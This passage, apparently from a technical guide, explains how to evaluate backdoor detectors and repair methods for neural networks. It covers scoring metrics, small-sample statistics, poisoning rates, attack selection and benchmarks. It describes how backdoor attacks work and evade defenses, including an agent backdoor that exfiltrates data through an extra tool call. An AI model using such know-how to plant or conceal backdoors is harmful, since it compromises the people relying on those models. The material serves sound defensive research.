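Moving the cutoff trades hits against false alarms. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots TPR against FPR for every possible cutoff, and the area under it, called AUC or AUROC, summarizes the curve in one number. Mazeika and colleagues explain that the AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. An AUC well below 0.5 is also informative, because a defender can do better than chance by reversing the detector's scores. This would have worked on two of the detectors, which some contestants pushed below 0.5 with the backdoored networks they trained.

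The AUC is useful for comparing detectors whose cutoffs nobody has set carefully, which is why *Stealthy Backdoors as Compression Artifacts* reports it for Neural Cleanse. But it averages over cutoffs that no user would choose. Consider two detectors, each tested on 100 backdoored and 100 clean models:

- Detector A gives 90 backdoored models higher scores than every clean model, and the other 10 lower scores than every clean model.
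- Detector B gives 10 clean models higher scores than every backdoored model, and the other 90 lower scores than every backdoored model.

In both cases the backdoored model scores higher in 9,000 of the 10,000 possible pairs, so both AUCs are 0.90. Detector A can find 90% of the backdoors with no false alarms. Detector B finds none until its user accepts an FPR of 10%, and then it finds all of them. In the repository with 10 backdoored models, Detector A would raise 9 alerts, all correct, and Detector B would raise 109, of which 99 would be false.

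A detector with a nearly perfect AUC can still miss some backdoors if the user tolerates no false alarms. The winning entry in the competition's detection track reached an AUC of 99.98% on 1,000 test networks, meaning it ordered about 50 of 250,000 pairs wrongly. If all 50 pairs involved the same clean network, that network outscored 50 of the 500 backdoored ones, and a user who tolerated no false alarms would miss 10% of the backdoors. A results table should therefore include the TPR at one or two stated FPRs next to the AUC, along with how the evaluator set the cutoff.

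### How TrojAI scored its detectors

TrojAI required each detector to return a probability p that a model contained a backdoor. Reese and colleagues report that the program first ranked submissions by cross-entropy. The penalty is −ln(p) for a backdoored model and −ln(1 − p) for a clean one, and a detector's score is its average penalty, so lower is better. The leaderboard also showed the Brier score, the average squared difference between p and the truth (1 for backdoored, 0 for clean). The table gives the penalty for four answers when the model is clean.

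| Probability given to a clean model | Cross-entropy | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.25 |
| 0.90 | 2.30 | 0.81 |
| 0.99 | 4.61 | 0.98 |

Under cross-entropy, giving a clean model a 0.99 probability of having a backdoor produces almost seven times the loss of answering 0.5. It also produces twice the loss of answering 0.90, although both answers lead to the same wrong verdict. An answer of exactly 1 would in principle produce an infinite loss. The pass mark in NIST's *TrojAI Round 1 Completion* (2020) was a cross-entropy below 0.3465, half the loss of answering 0.5. A detector that gave the correct answer a probability of 0.71 on every model would just pass.

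According to Reese and colleagues, the early detectors were reasonably accurate but poorly calibrated, meaning that their probabilities did not match how often they were right. Teams spent a lot of time on calibration and learned to clip their probabilities away from 0 and 1. If a detector is right about 19 models in 20 and always gives its answer a probability of 0.99, its average cross-entropy is 0.24. Clipping those probabilities to 0.95 improves the score to 0.20 without changing any verdicts.

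The program eventually made ROC-AUC its primary metric, to measure how well a detector distinguishes backdoored models from clean ones without penalizing poor calibration. AUC and cross-entropy can lead to different conclusions about the same detector. In one malware round, a detector based on weight statistics had an AUC of 0.72, clearly better than guessing, but a cross-entropy of 0.97, worse than the 0.69 it would have scored by answering 0.5 every time. Cross-entropy penalizes confident mistakes, which matter to a user who takes the probabilities literally. Neither metric measures how the detector performs at the cutoff a user would set.

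NIST's leaderboard listed each team's submission with the lowest cross-entropy, along with a 95% confidence interval. Choosing the best of many submissions tends to make a detector look slightly better than it is. NIST warns that the scores apply only to the dataset tested and do not indicate a detector's general quality.

### How much a small test can show

A detector that flags 10 out of 10 backdoored models may still have a true hit rate well below 100%. With a true rate of 69%, it would flag all ten about 2.5% of the time (0.69^10 ≈ 0.025). The usual 95% confidence interval leaves out 2.5% at each end, so here it runs from 69% to 100%. The table applies this exact binomial method to five results from tests of three detectors.

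| Test | Result | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse, backdoored models flagged | 6 of 6 | 54% to 100% |
| Neural Cleanse, clean models flagged | 0 of 5 | 0% to 52% |
| Microsoft's scanner, backdoored models flagged | 36 of 41 | 74% to 96% |
| Microsoft's scanner, clean models flagged | 0 of 13 | 0% to 25% |
| Weight-based trigger recovery, backdoors solved | 14 of 14 | 77% to 100% |

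Wang and colleagues compared six backdoored models with five clean originals, because two of the backdoored models came from the same original. The figures for Microsoft's scanner, which reconstructs triggers in language models, come from *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) and cover backdoors with a fixed output. The last row comes from Khilar's *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), whose method identifies one of the trigger's tokens from a language model's weights.

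The intervals for false alarms matter most where backdoors are rare. Microsoft's scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, which is compatible with an FPR of zero but also with one of 25%. At 25%, it would raise almost 250 false alarms on the 990 clean models in the repository. Showing that the FPR is below 1% takes about 370 clean models with no false alarms.

These calculations assume that the models are independent. Ten copies of one base model, all fine-tuned with the same trigger, provide much less evidence than ten separate backdoors. Khilar dealt with this by counting independent backdoors, and fixed the detection rule before building the triggers used to test it. The intervals do not account for differences between the test models and the ones a user will meet, which may matter more than chance variation in a small sample.

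### Poison that a filter leaves behind

A filter for training data can have a good hit rate and still fail to protect the model. In the red-square attack, 500 of 50,000 images have the trigger. A filter that removes 90% of them leaves 50 poisoned images. If it also discards 5% of the clean images, 47,075 images remain and the poisoning rate is still about 0.1%.

Evaluators seldom test such low rates, so they know less about them. Abad and colleagues tested 0.5% as an example of a subtle attack, but only about 5% of the papers they surveyed used that rate. Schneider and colleagues' attack on ImageNet altered only about 0.16% of the training images and succeeded 81% of the time on average. Leaving 0.1% of the training data poisoned may therefore be enough for an attack to work, depending on the trigger.

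The number of poisoned examples left may matter as well as their share. *SilentCall* (2026) describes a backdoor that makes a language-model agent send data to an attacker through an extra tool call. The paper varied the numbers of poisoned and ordinary training examples independently and found that whether the model learned the backdoor depended on the absolute number of poisoned ones. If the same holds for image classifiers, mixing the 50 leftover images into a larger clean dataset would not make them harmless. Papers should report the number as well as the percentage.

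The hit rate also depends on the strength of the attack. Filters such as ABL assume that a model learns poisoned examples first, so they flag the examples with the lowest loss (prediction error) early in training. In *Prototype-Guided Robust Learning against Backdoor Attacks*, Guo, Pintor and colleagues (2025) found that this works for strong backdoors but becomes unreliable if the trigger is small, the poisoning rate is low, or the attacker adds "cover" samples, which contain the trigger but keep their correct labels. The model then learns the ordinary images first, so the poisoned ones no longer have the lowest loss.

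The main score for a filter should be the attack success rate of a model trained on the data it keeps. Abad and colleagues found that on CIFAR-100, methods that filter outliers, such as Spectral Signatures, often preserved clean accuracy but left a high attack success rate. Readers who saw only the accuracy or the number of images removed might have thought the defense had worked.

An input filter needs the same kind of follow-up. If a backdoor attack succeeds 98% of the time without the filter, and the filter stops 90% of triggered inputs, up to about 10% of attempts may still succeed. An attacker who can try repeatedly will soon get through.

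### Finding the right trigger

Some detectors also name the target class or reconstruct the trigger. Mazeika and colleagues evaluated these tasks in separate competition tracks, using only networks known to contain backdoors. They scored predictions of the target class by accuracy and predictions of the trigger's position and shape by intersection over union (IoU), the area the predicted and true patches share divided by the total area they cover. The best entries reached 98.6% accuracy on the target class but an IoU of only 28.4% on the trigger.

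IoU is a strict measure for small patches. If the real trigger and the prediction are both 3 by 3 squares, and the prediction is off by one pixel horizontally and one vertically, they share 4 pixels and cover 14 in total, so the IoU is 29%. A prediction this close could still be useful to a defender. The competition's average also includes predictions that missed the trigger altogether.

Another way to score a recovered trigger is to put it on clean images and measure its attack success rate. *UNICORN* (2023) uses this score and explains that a trigger similar to the planted one can also activate the backdoor. Some methods can score poorly on this test. *TIJO* (2023) reconstructs triggers for models that answer questions about pictures. Its success rate was typically near zero when it reconstructed the trigger as an image patch, but often close to 100% for backdoors with only a visual trigger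 when it reconstructed the trigger as a pattern in the model's internal image features.

Scoring a recovered trigger by its position and scoring it by its effect can give opposite results. In the two models Wang and colleagues took from an earlier attack, Neural Cleanse recovered triggers in a different part of the image from the originals. One had an L1 norm of 311, compared with 3,481 for the original. Yet every trigger it recovered, in all six models, had an attack success rate above 97.5%. The two displaced triggers would have counted as failures if scored by IoU.

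A trigger can also have a high success rate without coming from an attacker. *Pick your Poison* (2023) reports that Neural Cleanse found an almost perfectly effective trigger for a class that nobody had poisoned. On CIFAR-10, one of its reconstructed triggers looked like an airplane, so the model answered "airplane". Clean models contain patterns like these too. If a detector finds one in a backdoored model, the test records a hit even though the detector has not found the backdoor.

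In *Imperceptible and Multi-channel Backdoor Attack against Deep Neural Networks*, Neural Cleanse correctly flagged a Tiny ImageNet model as backdoored but failed to recover the true triggers. In *Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks* (2021), Neural Cleanse named the wrong target class for one backdoored model and reconstructed an incorrect trigger.

A defender who knows the target class can often weaken the backdoor even with an inaccurate trigger, by training the model to label images correctly when they contain that trigger. *Isolate Trigger* (2025) notes that even randomly generated images, used as triggers in this way, reduce the attack success rate to below 30% if the class is right. With the wrong class, the defender would be training away a weakness that the attacker does not use. The paper also argues that reconstructing the trigger precisely has become more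 important, because newer attacks hide it among the image's ordinary features and an imprecise search may recover those features instead.

Evaluators can guard against lucky hits by counting a detection only when the detector identifies the correct target class. A detector that flagged every ten-class model and picked a class at random would have a TPR of 100% under the usual rule and about 10% under this one. The stricter rule can't be applied to every method, because some detectors may return no class or trigger to check. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (2024) explains that some detectors are classifiers trained on collections of clean and backdoored models, and that they classify a new model by its weight statistics or its answers to certain queries. When such a detector returns no class or trigger, the evaluator has to find out in other ways whether it responds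 to the backdoor or to some other difference between the clean and backdoored models.

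## Choosing the attacks, datasets and architectures to test on

A repair can remove one kind of backdoor completely and leave another almost untouched. Its scores therefore apply only to the attacks, datasets and network architectures it was tested on, so an evaluator should choose these to cover the main ways backdoors differ.

### How attacks differ

The most visible difference is what the trigger does to an image. The table describes six attacks that appear often in recent evaluations.

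| Attack | What the trigger does | Labels of altered training images |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Replaces a few pixels with a fixed patch | Changed |
| Blended | Mixes a faint picture, such as a cartoon cat, over the whole image | Changed |
| WaNet | Shifts pixels slightly, so that the image warps | Changed |
| AdvDoor | Adds one faint noise pattern, optimized to push images toward the target class | Changed |
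| Narcissus | Adds faint optimized noise to images of the target class | Kept correct |
| IAD | Adds a different trigger to each image | Changed |

BadNets turns an image x into (1 − m)·x + m·p, where p is the pattern and m is a mask that equals 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere. Blended uses (1 − α)·x + α·p, where α is a small number that applies to every pixel. Neural Cleanse searches for a small m, so it has a good chance of working against BadNets but much less chance against WaNet, which has no mask or pattern to find.

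Attacks also differ in where they are stealthy. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space*, distinguish stealth in the pixels, in the features and in the weights. An attack is stealthy in the pixels if people cannot see the trigger. It is stealthy in the features if triggered images produce much the same internal responses as ordinary ones, and in the weights if no small group of neurons stands out. They examined the weights with a measure called TAC, which gives each neuron k a score:

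- TAC(k) = average over clean images x of ‖f_k(x) − f_k(T(x))‖

Here f_k is the neuron's output and T adds the trigger, so a high score means the neuron reacts strongly to the trigger. In the backdoored models, some neurons scored far higher than any in a clean model, and pruning and fine-tuning can work by suppressing them. Computing TAC requires the trigger, so an evaluator who planted the backdoor can do it but a defender without the trigger cannot.

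A backdoor with an invisible trigger can be easier to remove than one with an obvious trigger. Xu, Liu and colleagues trained backdoored CIFAR-10 models at a 5% poisoning rate and applied four pruning methods. The average ASR afterward was 33.9% for BadNets and 2.6% for WaNet. They suggest that an attack which changes few pixels needs more influential features to succeed, which makes it more conspicuous inside the network. Testing only subtle triggers could therefore make a pruning method look better than it is.

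The choice of attack can reverse the ranking of two defenses. The next table gives the ASR that Xu, Liu and colleagues measured before and after three repairs of the same kind of network. I-BAU trains the model against the changes that mislead it most, and FT-SAM fine-tunes it in a way that targets neurons with unusually large weights.

| Attack | No repair | Plain fine-tuning | I-BAU | FT-SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
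| BadNets | 100% | 44.0% | 76.0% | 2.8% |
| Blended | 100% | 99.6% | 8.8% | 1.7% |
| WaNet | 99.4% | 1.0% | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| AdvDoor | 100% | 68.7% | 17.0% | 1.2% |
| Narcissus | 99.6% | 92.9% | 51.7% | 24.0% |
| Grond | 98.0% | 94.3% | 93.9% | 80.1% |

Plain fine-tuning beats I-BAU when tested on BadNets alone, but I-BAU wins by 90 points when tested on Blended alone. Testing on WaNet does not distinguish the three repairs because all of them remove it. Xu, Liu and colleagues designed their Grond attack to resist this kind of repair by spreading the backdoor over many neurons, so its strong results are unsurprising. Grond also requires control of training, which an attacker who can only supply data does not have.

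### Poisoning rate and trigger size

Evaluators usually report an attack's strength as a poisoning rate, but the same rate can have different effects on different datasets. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) kept the rate at 1% and varied the size of the training set. The attacks' success rates changed, but in no consistent direction. They concluded that matching the percentage alone is not enough to compare attacks across datasets of different sizes.

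For clean-label attacks, a reported poisoning rate may also be a share of the target class instead of the whole training set. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) uses a default rate of 10% for six dirty-label and four clean-label attacks, with airplane as the target class on CIFAR-10. Ten percent of the training set is 5,000 images, which is also the number of airplanes, so the clean-label rate could mean poisoning every airplane or, if it is a share of the target class, only 500 of them.

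Schwarzschild and colleagues found a strong correlation between patch size and attack success, and recommended comparing attacks with identical patches. For faint noise, the equivalent setting is the largest change allowed to any pixel. Some attacks described as clean-label distorted images enough for a person to notice, so Schwarzschild and colleagues limited the change to 8 on the brightness scale of 0 to 255.

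### What published evaluations cover

Abad and colleagues surveyed 183 papers and recorded the datasets, architectures, attacks, poisoning rates and metrics used in each, along with what the defender knew and could do. They found that most papers use three datasets, one to three types of network and one to five attacks.

More than 73% of the defenses were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10. MNIST contains small grayscale images of handwritten digits, which a simple network classifies almost perfectly. Only about 20% of papers used ImageNet-1K, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. In their conclusion, Abad and colleagues make the much stronger claim that 73% tested "only" on MNIST or CIFAR-10. The weaker claim is safer to quote because most papers used three datasets.

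BadNets and Blended, both from 2017, are the most common attacks, and none of the five most common is newer than 2021. Most of those five use visible triggers and change the labels of the poisoned examples. Only 9 of the 183 papers report how stealthy their attacks are. The most common architecture is ResNet, a family of convolutional networks, which scan an image with small local filters. Abad and colleagues worry that some defenses may depend on features specific to that design.

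A paper can include many attacks and still leave out much of this variety. Five kinds of colored patch, for example, would all test roughly the same ability. Abad and colleagues therefore recommend putting diversity before number when choosing what to test. They suggest using simple and complex datasets, different families of network, and attacks that are stealthy in different places. They give Adap-blend as an example of an attack that is hidden in the features but not in the pixels. WaNet is hidden in the pixels but not in the features.

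Newer papers often test a wider range of attacks, but many still get their main results from small images. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling*, from August 2026, tests ten attacks. Its main results come from CIFAR-10 and the traffic signs of GTSRB, while the results for ImageNet-1K and vision transformers, which may be more informative, are in an appendix.

Evaluators also have to decide how much clean data the defender has. *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (2024), a comparison of repair methods, covers eight types of attack, three datasets and four architectures, and repeats the tests with three amounts of available data. This took 122,236 experiments. Few research groups could run that many for each new defense, so most have to choose a small subset of the combinations.

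### Checking that the attack works

An evaluation first needs to measure the ASR with no defense, because if the attack already fails, a low ASR with the defense isn't evidence that the defense works.

Abad and colleagues ran five attacks against four architectures on three datasets and published the average results without a defense. The table gives the lowest and highest ASR among the four architectures.

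| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 99.9–100% | 97.4–99.3% | 79.7–83.3% |
| Blended | 100% | 37.0–99.5% | 84.7–90.8% |
| WaNet | 54.4–99.9% | 34.2–47.9% | 47.9–68.1% |
| AdvDoor | 2.7–5.9% | 95.8–100% | 0.0–0.1% |
| Narcissus | 0.1–0.2% | 47.2–84.0% | 0.2–1.7% |

AdvDoor worked almost perfectly on CIFAR-100 but failed on MNIST and ImageNet-1K, as did Narcissus. A defense tested against AdvDoor on MNIST would therefore finish with an ASR of about 5% even if it did nothing. Abad and colleagues noticed these failures and left some of the affected results out of their charts.

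Partial failures are harder to notice. On CIFAR-100, WaNet's undefended ASR was below 50% on every architecture, so a defense that leaves it at 40% achieves little. Blended reached 99.5% on a vision transformer but only 37% on VGG-19, an older convolutional network, so a defense tested against Blended on both networks faces attacks of very different strength. These figures also seem to combine several poisoning rates, so an average of 50% could mean an attack that works well at 20% poisoning and hardly at all at 0.5%. Evaluations should report the undefended ASR for each combination tested.

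An attack may fail only because the setup was wrong for it. Xu, Liu and colleagues measured an undefended ASR of 100% for AdvDoor and 81.3% for Narcissus on a 200-class subset of ImageNet. The smaller number of classes may partly explain why Narcissus worked better there than on ImageNet-1K. A clean-label attacker who alters every image in one class poisons 0.5% of a 200-class dataset but only 0.1% of ImageNet-1K. AdvDoor changes labels and does not have this limit, so its failure on ImageNet-1K probably has more to do with the experimental setup. Whatever the cause, the evaluator has to fix the attack or leave it out before judging any defense.

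Attacks have long been sensitive to details of the test setup. Schwarzschild and colleagues reproduced an early clean-label backdoor in its original setting, with 500 altered CIFAR-10 images, and it succeeded 86% of the time. It succeeded 1% of the time in their standard benchmark, which used the same number of altered images but halved the permitted change to each pixel and used more common networks. Another attack's success rate fell from 69% to 18% when they replaced the original network, a variant of the older AlexNet, with ResNet-18. Evaluators should therefore expect to recheck a published attack on each new network.

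The attack should also leave clean accuracy close to normal, because an owner would reject a model that performs badly. WaNet reduced the accuracy of DenseNet-121 on MNIST from 99.1% to 76.8%, and Blended reduced that of VGG-19 on CIFAR-100 from 72.4% to 54.4%. These attacks do not meet the attacker's requirement of being imperceptible, so repairing the models has little practical value.

Checking that the attack worked also matters when testing detectors. Abad and colleagues poisoned ten models and tested three detectors on them: Neural Cleanse, UNICORN and BAN. The detectors found models with working BadNets and AdvDoor backdoors, but Narcissus evaded them where it worked. On MNIST, they flagged few of the AdvDoor and Narcissus models, which is reasonable because those models had no working backdoor. Counting those models as backdoored would make the detectors' true positive rates look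 worse than they were.

### Results on small and large datasets

In their main experiments, Abad and colleagues tested about 15 defenses at four poisoning rates from 0.5% to 20%, plus a run without poisoning for comparison. They ran more than 3,000 experiments and kept every defense at the default settings in its published code.

On MNIST, several defenses did well. PDB, which plants its own harmless backdoor during training to override the attacker's, kept accuracy near 99% with an ASR below 10%. On CIFAR-100, NAD had the best overall results on convolutional networks, with accuracy from the mid-60s to the mid-70s and an ASR of about 25%. On ImageNet-1K, nearly every defense failed. The table gives the ImageNet-1K averages at a 1% poisoning rate, where undefended models trained without poison averaged about 69% accuracy.

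| Defense | When it acts | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metasift | Before training | 70.8% | 0.2% |
| BadExpert | After training | 76.8% | 57.3% |
| CBD | During training | 32.7% | 27.8% |
| Scale-Up | After training | 19.6% | 84.7% |
| Spectral Signatures | During training | 16.0% | 84.6% |
| Trap and Replace | During training | 14.6% | 2.9% |
| I-BAU | After training | 2.1% | 0.9% |
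| ABL | During training | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| NAD | After training | 0.1% | 50.0% |
| Reback | During training | 0.1% | 57.1% |

Metasift, which tries to pick out a clean subset of the training data, was the only defense that removed the backdoor and kept the model useful. BadExpert, an input filter, kept accuracy but let more than half of the attacks through. With the other defenses, the model lost most or all of its accuracy, and some also left the ASR high.

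Metasift's success on ImageNet-1K covers only three dirty-label attacks, BadNets, Blended and WaNet, because AdvDoor and Narcissus did not work on that dataset. On CIFAR-100, Metasift kept only 9% to 13% accuracy, and its ASR rose from 8.3% at the lowest poisoning rate to 68.3% at the highest. This may be because a small part of CIFAR-100 contains too few images to train on, while a small part of ImageNet-1K is still large. A user with a medium-sized dataset could not rely on the ImageNet-1K result.

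Xu, Liu and colleagues also found that results changed with the dataset. FT-SAM, their most effective repair on CIFAR-10, reduced AdvDoor's success rate to 1.2% there but left it at 98.9% on the 200-class subset of ImageNet. CLP, a pruning method, reduced WaNet's success rate to 2.1% on CIFAR-10 but left it at 99.8% on the subset. Without a defense, both attacks succeeded at least 99% of the time on both datasets, so a weaker attack cannot explain the difference.

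### When accuracy is at chance, ASR means nothing

Several ImageNet-1K models in the table had an accuracy of 0.1%, the same as random guessing among 1,000 classes, so their ASRs, which ranged from 0% to 57%, don't measure a backdoor's effect.

Like the wrecked model in the scoring example, a model that gives every image the same label has an ASR of either 100% or 0%, so the average over several such models is the share that happened to settle on the target class. This probably happened with NAD, whose average ASR was 50.0% at four of the five poisoning rates and 42.9% at the other. It was 50.0% even with no poisoned images, when there was no backdoor to activate. The 42.9% is three models in seven, and Reback's figures (50.0%, 57.1% and 62.5%) also match whole numbers of models out of seven or eight.

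ABL shows how misleading ASR can be when it is reported without accuracy. On ImageNet-1K, accuracy was 0.2% or less at poisoning rates of 0.5%, 1% and 20%, so the model was useless at all three. ASR was 0.0% at the two lower rates and 100% at 20%, which on its own might suggest that ABL stops weak attacks perfectly and fails against strong ones.

Abad and colleagues encountered the same problem with a measure of their own. To show how much a defense's ASR depends on the dataset, they proposed the mean absolute difference score (MADS). For each experiment, they take the ASR on every dataset, find the average distance from the mean, and then average over all experiments:

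- MADS = average over experiments e and datasets i of |ASR(e, i) − mean ASR(e)|

If a defense leaves an ASR of 10%, 40% and 70% on three datasets, the mean is 40%, the distances from the mean are 30, 0 and 30, and the MADS is 20 points. A lower score means a more consistent defense. Trap and Replace, I-BAU and PDB scored lowest. However, on ImageNet-1K, I-BAU left the model with almost no accuracy, Trap and Replace left it with about 15%, and PDB produced no results. A defense that destroys the model on every dataset would have a perfect MADS of zero, as long as the destroyed models don't default to predicting the target class.

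The simplest safeguard is to report clean accuracy next to every ASR and leave the ASR blank when accuracy is close to chance. In the survey, only about 48% of papers at AI conferences and 39% at security conferences reported clean accuracy, so readers often cannot check this themselves.

### Architecture, trigger and poisoning rate

The other results are mostly on CIFAR-100, where more of the defenses kept their models working. Trap and Replace reduced the ASR to about 7% on DenseNet-121, with 63% accuracy, but only to about 51% on ViT-B/16, a vision transformer. Vision transformers divide the image into patches and relate them all to each other, unlike convolutional filters. The average ASR before the defense was similar on the two networks, roughly 75% and 77%, so the difference probably comes from the defense. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (2026) also reports that defenses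 that work well on convolutional networks do significantly worse on transformers, citing results from the *BackdoorBench* leaderboard.

Transformers are not always harder to defend. On ImageNet-1K, a vision transformer with Metasift had the highest usable accuracy of any combination tested. An evaluator needs at least one transformer and one non-transformer, because results on one do not predict results on the other.

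The form of the trigger made little difference on MNIST, where NAD and PDB handled all three working attacks. It mattered much more on CIFAR-100. PDB and NAD reduced the ASR of some simpler triggers to 1% or less while keeping 60% to 70% accuracy, but Narcissus was harder to defend against. Trap and Replace offered the best compromise against it, with an ASR of about 22% and an accuracy of about 53%. AIBD and Metasift had lower ASRs, but their accuracy was in single digits.

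A defense that handles difficult attacks can still fail on an easy one. Incompatibility Clustering, which filters the training data, left BadNets with an ASR of 93.8% on CIFAR-100. BadNets, the oldest attack, is therefore worth keeping in a test suite even though most defenses can stop it.

Abad and colleagues conclude that defenses become less robust as the poisoning rate rises, but their CIFAR-100 results are more mixed:

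| Defense | ASR at 0.5% | ASR at 1% | ASR at 5% | ASR at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral Signatures | 41.4% | 63.5% | 79.6% | 95.3% |
| Scale-Up | 48.6% | 62.4% | 78.0% | 84.3% |
| NAD | 32.0% | 33.2% | 20.5% | 25.0% |
| PDB | 34.3% | 36.7% | 22.0% | 20.7% |
| Trap and Replace | 26.7% | 18.1% | 17.9% | 17.5% |

The ASR roughly doubled for the first two defenses and fell for the other three. A higher poisoning rate usually makes an attack stronger, but it may also make the backdoor easier to find or override. Part of the increase in the first two rows may come from the stronger attack, and measuring that part would require the undefended ASR at each rate. A test at a single rate could favor either group of defenses, so the suite should include a low rate and a high one.

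The runs without poisoning are also useful. Undefended CIFAR-100 models averaged about 80% accuracy. With a defense and no attack, the average was 71.6% for PDB, 68.3% for NAD, 55.3% for Trap and Replace and 39.6% for I-BAU. Even the better defenses lowered a clean model's accuracy by about ten points.

### Limits of the review

The review by Abad and colleagues is strong evidence that a good result on one dataset often does not carry over to another, but weaker evidence that any particular defense is bad. As Abad and colleagues acknowledge, several defenses would probably perform better with settings other than the defaults, especially on ImageNet-1K if the developers chose the defaults for smaller images. The results describe what a user would get by downloading the code and running it unchanged.

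They also tested fewer than a tenth of the defenses they surveyed, choosing only those with working public code. Some runs did not finish, so the averages for different defenses do not always cover the same experiments. This may be why BadExpert's accuracy on ImageNet-1K was higher than that of the undefended models, although an input filter may also gain accuracy by rejecting difficult images. Small differences between rows in the ImageNet table are therefore unreliable, but the difference between 71% and 0.1% accuracy is large enough to trust.

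The survey covers nine leading conferences and no journals, so its percentages describe only those conferences. The experiments cover only images, so they provide no evidence on how text defenses perform, although text has received more attention since 2022.

### A small suite with a reason for each choice

Suppose a developer claims that a new method repairs image classifiers downloaded from untrusted sources. The defender has the weights and 1% of the clean training data. The attacker may have controlled training, so the suite should include attacks that use that power. Six attacks cover the main differences:

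- **BadNets** has a small visible patch. It allows comparison with most earlier papers and catches methods that fail on easy cases.
- **Blended** covers the whole image, so a method that only looks for small triggers will miss it.
- **WaNet** adds no pattern at all, which tests methods that reconstruct one.
- **IAD** changes its trigger from image to image, which tests methods that assume a single fixed trigger.
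- **Narcissus** keeps the labels correct and survived most of the repairs that Xu, Liu and colleagues tried.
- **Grond** spreads the backdoor across the weights, where a repair method has to work.

AdvDoor is left out because Narcissus and Grond also use faint optimized noise. Grond was not designed against this new defense, so it does not replace an adaptive attack.

The developer could test on CIFAR-10 and the 200-class subset of ImageNet. CIFAR-10 makes the results comparable with earlier work, and the subset has larger and more varied images but takes much less computation than ImageNet-1K. In the experiments by Xu, Liu and colleagues, all six attacks worked on undefended models, with an ASR of at least 97% on CIFAR-10 and 81% on the subset. A claim about models with a thousand classes would still need tests on ImageNet-1K. BadNets and Blended are the safest choices of attack there, since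 both had an undefended ASR of about 80% or more on all four architectures.

ResNet-18 and ViT-B/16 are reasonable networks to test on. ResNet-18 is close to what most papers use, and ViT-B/16 shows whether the defense depends on convolutional filters. An attack may perform differently on a transformer than on ResNet-18, so the developer has to measure its results again on ViT-B/16.

Each attack needs testing at two poisoning rates. For the four dirty-label attacks, these could be 1% and 5% of the training set, the most common rates in published work. Narcissus and Grond alter only images from the target class, so 10% and 50% of that class are clearer choices. Those rates equal 1% and 5% of the CIFAR-10 training set, but only 0.05% and 0.25% of the 200-class subset. The developer should report the number of poisoned images in every case.

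Six attacks at two strengths each, on two datasets and two networks, make 48 backdoored models. Four clean models, one for each combination of dataset and network, show how much the repair harms a model that has no backdoor. That makes 52 models before any repeated runs, far fewer than in the large comparisons.

Before applying the repair, the developer measures the ASR and clean accuracy of all 48 backdoored models. One possible rule is to keep a model only if its ASR is at least 80% and its accuracy is within two points of the matching clean model. The exact numbers matter less than setting them before seeing how the repair performs. If an attack fails the rule, the developer can adjust the attack and try again, and should report any combination that never passes as untested. Attacks too weak to pass may still be real threats, so the claim should state that it covers only attacks that pass.

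A claim about a filter that cleans training data would need a different suite. The attacker in that setting only supplies examples, so Grond, which requires control of training, does not apply. Adap-blend would be a good replacement because it gives poisoned images internal representations similar to those of clean images, and many filters rely on a difference between the two.

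## Using shared benchmarks

A shared benchmark is a public collection of code, data, trained models and results that lets different teams test under the same conditions. Testing a new repair method properly means running it on dozens of backdoored models and comparing it with older defenses on the same models. Few teams can do all of this alone, and a team that reimplements a rival's defense badly will make its own look better. Wu and colleagues built BackdoorBench because they found that papers usually compared a new method with only a few earlier ones, on a small number of models and datasets.

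### What a benchmark can and cannot fix

In *Supplementary Material of “BackdoorBench”* (2022), Wu, Chen and colleagues list the settings behind their first set of results. The BadNets trigger is a white square in the lower right corner, 3 by 3 pixels by default and larger on Tiny ImageNet. Blended always mixes a Hello Kitty picture into the image at 20% strength, and every attack uses class 0 as its target. Most models train for 100 passes through the data on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, 50 on GTSRB and 200 on Tiny ImageNet. Repair methods such as fine-tuning and Neural Cleanse get 5% of the training set as clean data, which is 2,500 images on CIFAR-10. The code computes the same scores for every run, including clean accuracy, ASR and R-Acc.

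With these settings fixed, a difference between two repair methods can't come from one team using a weaker attack, but it may still come from how well each method's own settings suit the test.

A benchmark cannot make different kinds of defense comparable. BackdoorBench scores both ABL and fine-tuning, but an owner without the training data cannot use ABL, however well it scores. Published results also depend on the benchmark's 5% clean-data setting. If a developer claims that a method works with 1%, the developer has to rerun the other defenses with 1% to compare them fairly, because their published results assume more clean data.

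The stored attacks are also older than any new defense, so nobody designed them to defeat it.

### Why 11,492 pairs and not 15,360

The benchmark has two main versions. A "pair" is one attack against one defense, on one dataset and architecture and at one poisoning rate.

| | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks in the code | 8 | 20 |
| Defenses in the code | 9 | 32 |
| Attacks and defenses evaluated | 8 and 9 | 12 and 16 |
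| Poisoning rates | 5 | 5 |
| Datasets | 4 | 4 |
| Architectures | 5, all convolutional | 4, including a vision transformer |
| Reported pairs | 8,000 | 11,492 |

The current code includes 20 attacks and 32 defenses, which could form 640 combinations, but the evaluation covers 192 of them (12 attacks × 16 defenses). Users may therefore find a method in the code but no results for it.

Running those 192 combinations at five poisoning rates (0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 10%) on four datasets and four architectures would give 15,360 pairs, not counting the undefended runs. The reported total is about a quarter lower. Wu and colleagues do not explain the gap, but two problems they described in the 2022 supplement probably account for much of it.

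Some defenses only work on certain networks. The pruning methods ANP, EP and BNP use information from batch normalization layers, which rescale a network's internal values during training. Two of the four architectures, ConvNeXt-tiny and ViT-B/16, normally use a different kind of normalization. If none of the three methods ran on these two architectures, 1,440 pairs would be missing.

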